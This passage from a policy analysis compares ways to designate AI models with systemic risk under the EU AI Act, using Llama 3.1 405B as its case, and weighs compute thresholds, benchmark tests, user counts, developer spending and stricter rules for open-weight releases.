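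The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either institution can extend that period by another three months.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. The French company Mistral would be an obvious beneficiary, because Epoch AI estimates the training compute of two Mistral models at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the current threshold but far below 10^26. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who had supported California's SB 1047, also favoured revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut the classification. The Act already lets providers do this when they notify the Commission,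 so the new route would presumably be broader.

Erben and colleagues gave the most specific advice. They recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they wanted the tier to contain only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year. Compute for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold annually, so each review would have to allow for a doubling before the next. If capable models later needed much less compute to train, they preferred using the Act's other powers to lowering the threshold, which would bring many old models back in.

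That advice is now partly out of date. A threshold of 10^26 would be above the training compute of most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would still belong in the tier if they matched the most advanced ones, but Anthropic would no longer have to notify the Commission because of their compute. The higher threshold would avoid covering too many old models, but it would create a worse problem by missing these new ones.

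The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025. Reviewing the threshold was still one of its priorities for 2026, ahead of work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on reporting of an internal note. By April the Commission had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months.

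The 2026 amendments to the Act left the threshold at 10^25, and it appears to be unchanged as of early December 2026. National representatives discussed recent technological developments at the AI Board on 18 November, but Uuk's summary of the meeting mentions no decision on compute. The board expects to meet again in early March.

Meta's duties for the 405B begin on 2 August 2027. If the Commission adopted a higher threshold by the end of April 2027 and neither the Parliament nor the Council asked for more time, the presumption would end before Meta had to do anything about systemic risk. Meta would still have the ordinary duties, including technical documentation, because its licence does not qualify as open source.

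### Testing capabilities directly

CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, criticises compute thresholds for being one-dimensional and for departing from the Act's original approach, which was technology-neutral and focused on how people use AI systems. One alternative is to measure what models can do.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren designed such a test in another 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They then combined the results into a single score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which models differ most. The score equals 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

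Under the benchmark test, a regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. With GPT-4o as an illustrative reference, the threshold was 0.993. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.523 and came thirteenth, so it would have been outside the tier. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.827 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.108, so both would have been inside, although each took less than 10^25 operations to train. The test therefore reverses the compute threshold's result for all three of these open-weight models.

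The scores are only a proof of concept. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. The 405B's result also depends heavily on the method. It scored 35.9 per cent on the science questions in this study, whereas Meta reported 51.1 per cent on GPQA. Using Meta's figure in the formula raises the total to about 1.02, just above the threshold. A regulator would have to test GPT-4o by the same method, which might raise the threshold as well. Even so, a company could clearly gain a lot by choosing how to run the tests.

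The Joint Research Centre study would prevent some cheating by prescribing the test procedure in detail. It also relies on reputation, since a company that deliberately got a low score would make its model look weak. Open weights make cheating easier to detect because officials can download the model and repeat the test, but they can do so only once the model is available to everyone else too.

The study recommends updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months, and suggests that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. An early version of o1 scored 2.792, so the 405B would have been far below the threshold within a year of its release, even with Meta's higher science result.

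General ability is still only an indirect measure of danger. The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks for particular risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, though it describes those benchmarks as still in development. For an open-weight model, the benchmarks would have to measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals, because rewarding refusals would credit Meta for a safeguard that users can remove.

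### Counting users

The Act's existing test of a model's reach, 10,000 registered business users, is hard to apply to downloaded copies. To get around this, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues propose in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025) that any large service offering access to a model, through an app or a programming interface, report its monthly users for that model. Officials would then add up the figures from all services.

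Under this scheme, the cloud companies that host the 405B would do most of the reporting. The total would leave out individuals who run the model privately, but Röttger and colleagues expect them to be too few to matter when the threshold is likely to be in the millions. They reject download counts as a substitute because a download does not show how many people use a model, when, or whether they are in the EU. They leave open whether the Act lets the Commission demand such reports.

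No public figure exists for how many users the 405B has, so nobody can tell whether it would qualify. Regulators would also have to decide whether users of Hermes 4, a fine-tune of the 405B, count as users of the original.

User numbers are a sensible measure for some harms but a poor one for others. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias, such as a slight political slant that matters only when millions of people encounter it. They do not think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. For weapons, the worry is that one capable group might obtain a copy of the model, which a monthly user count would not show.

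### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed selecting companies instead of models for regulation, for example by their annual spending on AI research and development. A selected company would have duties concerning how it manages risk across its work, including models it uses only internally. A company's spending is also more stable than the relation between compute and capability.

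Meta spends tens of billions of dollars a year on research and development, so it would exceed any plausible threshold based on that spending. The rules would then cover both the 405B and Llama 3.3 70B, which performs similarly but falls below the current EU compute threshold. Meta could not avoid them by training more efficiently or by distilling a large model into a small one.

Selecting companies by their spending would work less well for cheap models such as DeepSeek-V3. As methods improve, more developers will be able to release similar models without spending enough to qualify. The approach also does not address modified copies. If Nous Research modifies the 405B, only its own spending counts, and that is tiny compared with Meta's.

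California and New York combine the two approaches, reserving their main duties for developers with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue. A revenue condition protects small companies, but it can only exclude models that a compute threshold would cover, not add efficient models that fall below it. It also works poorly for open-weight models, because a non-profit or young company with almost no revenue can release a powerful model that spreads just as easily as one from a large company.

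The table shows how each design would treat the 405B if it had applied at the release and if it applied now.

| Design | July 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered |
| More than 10^26 operations | Not covered | Not covered |
| One-tenth of the largest known run, updated continuously | Covered | Not covered |
| Benchmark score at least equal to the reference model's | Probably not covered | Not covered |
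| Number of users | Unknown | Unknown |
| Developer's spending | Covered through Meta | Covered through Meta |
| 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Not covered | Not covered |

### Whether open weights need a stricter rule

These designs could apply equally to open and hosted models. Some researchers think open models need extra precautions because nobody can undo a release. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that for some future models the risks of publishing the weights might outweigh the benefits. They wanted developers to assess those risks before release, including how people could misuse modified versions, and to consider giving access in stages.

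A lower compute threshold for open models would be the simplest way to write this into law. At 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU figure, it would cover Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. But at the chip prices used earlier for the 405B, a training run of that size costs only about $1.6 million, so the rule would also cover small companies and research groups that the current threshold does not. The gain would also be temporary, because if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress.

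Testing a model before release addresses the danger more directly than a compute threshold does. Meta effectively did this for the 405B with its two uplift studies. The model would probably have passed a mandatory test, though a good test would also have included a copy of the model with its refusals removed.

The opposing view is that only the added, or "marginal", risk should count. Zuckerberg took this position in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published with the 405B. He argued that models learn from information already on the internet, so assessments should start with whether a model can do more harm than information people can quickly find with a search engine. He also thought open models would be less likely to cause accidental harm, because more people can inspect them. He expected hostile states to steal closed models anyway. A month later, he and Spotify's chief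 executive, Daniel Ek, wrote in *The Economist* that regulating theoretical harms from open-source AI in advance would stifle innovation in Europe.

Zuckerberg had a commercial interest in this argument, but independent researchers have made it more carefully. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues accept that developers of open models cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. They set out six steps for judging the risk: identify the threat, establish how serious it is without open models, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed skipped some of these steps.

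Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use the same tools. They found considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people, which people were already making with open image generators. Those generators take very little compute to train. Epoch AI puts one of them, Stable Diffusion 3, below 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. A lower threshold for open language models would not have covered image generators, which present the clearest case of harm.

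On 30 July 2024, a week after the 405B's release, the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, published a report that President Biden had requested by executive order. The agency assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models by comparing them with closed models and other technologies, and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the open-weight models then available. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against indicators of risk, and keep the ability to act, including by limiting access to the weights of particular models.

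This was reasonable advice about the 405B, given what Meta's studies found. But when marginal risk is applied to a series of models, the baseline shifts, because once the 405B is available, it becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next release. Ten models in a row could each add a little risk without any of them looking dangerous compared with the one before. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Meta's weapons study used one when it compared teams using the model with teams that had only the internet.

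Both sides have shifted since. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told agencies to encourage open-weight models and left release decisions to developers. The same month, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, whose signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, goes much further. It argues that systemic risk changed drastically in 2026, when the latest models acquired dangerous abilities in cyberattacks. The letter is about frontier models in general, but if open-weight models gain those abilities, NTIA's 2024 finding will no longer be a good guide.

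NTIA also suggested watching the leading closed models for early signs of what open ones would soon be able to do. This could give governments time to prepare if they learn about a dangerous ability before an open-weight developer reproduces it. The cyber tests that the US government introduced in 2026 might provide such a warning. But developers take part voluntarily, so a company that declined could publish its weights before any official had tested the model.
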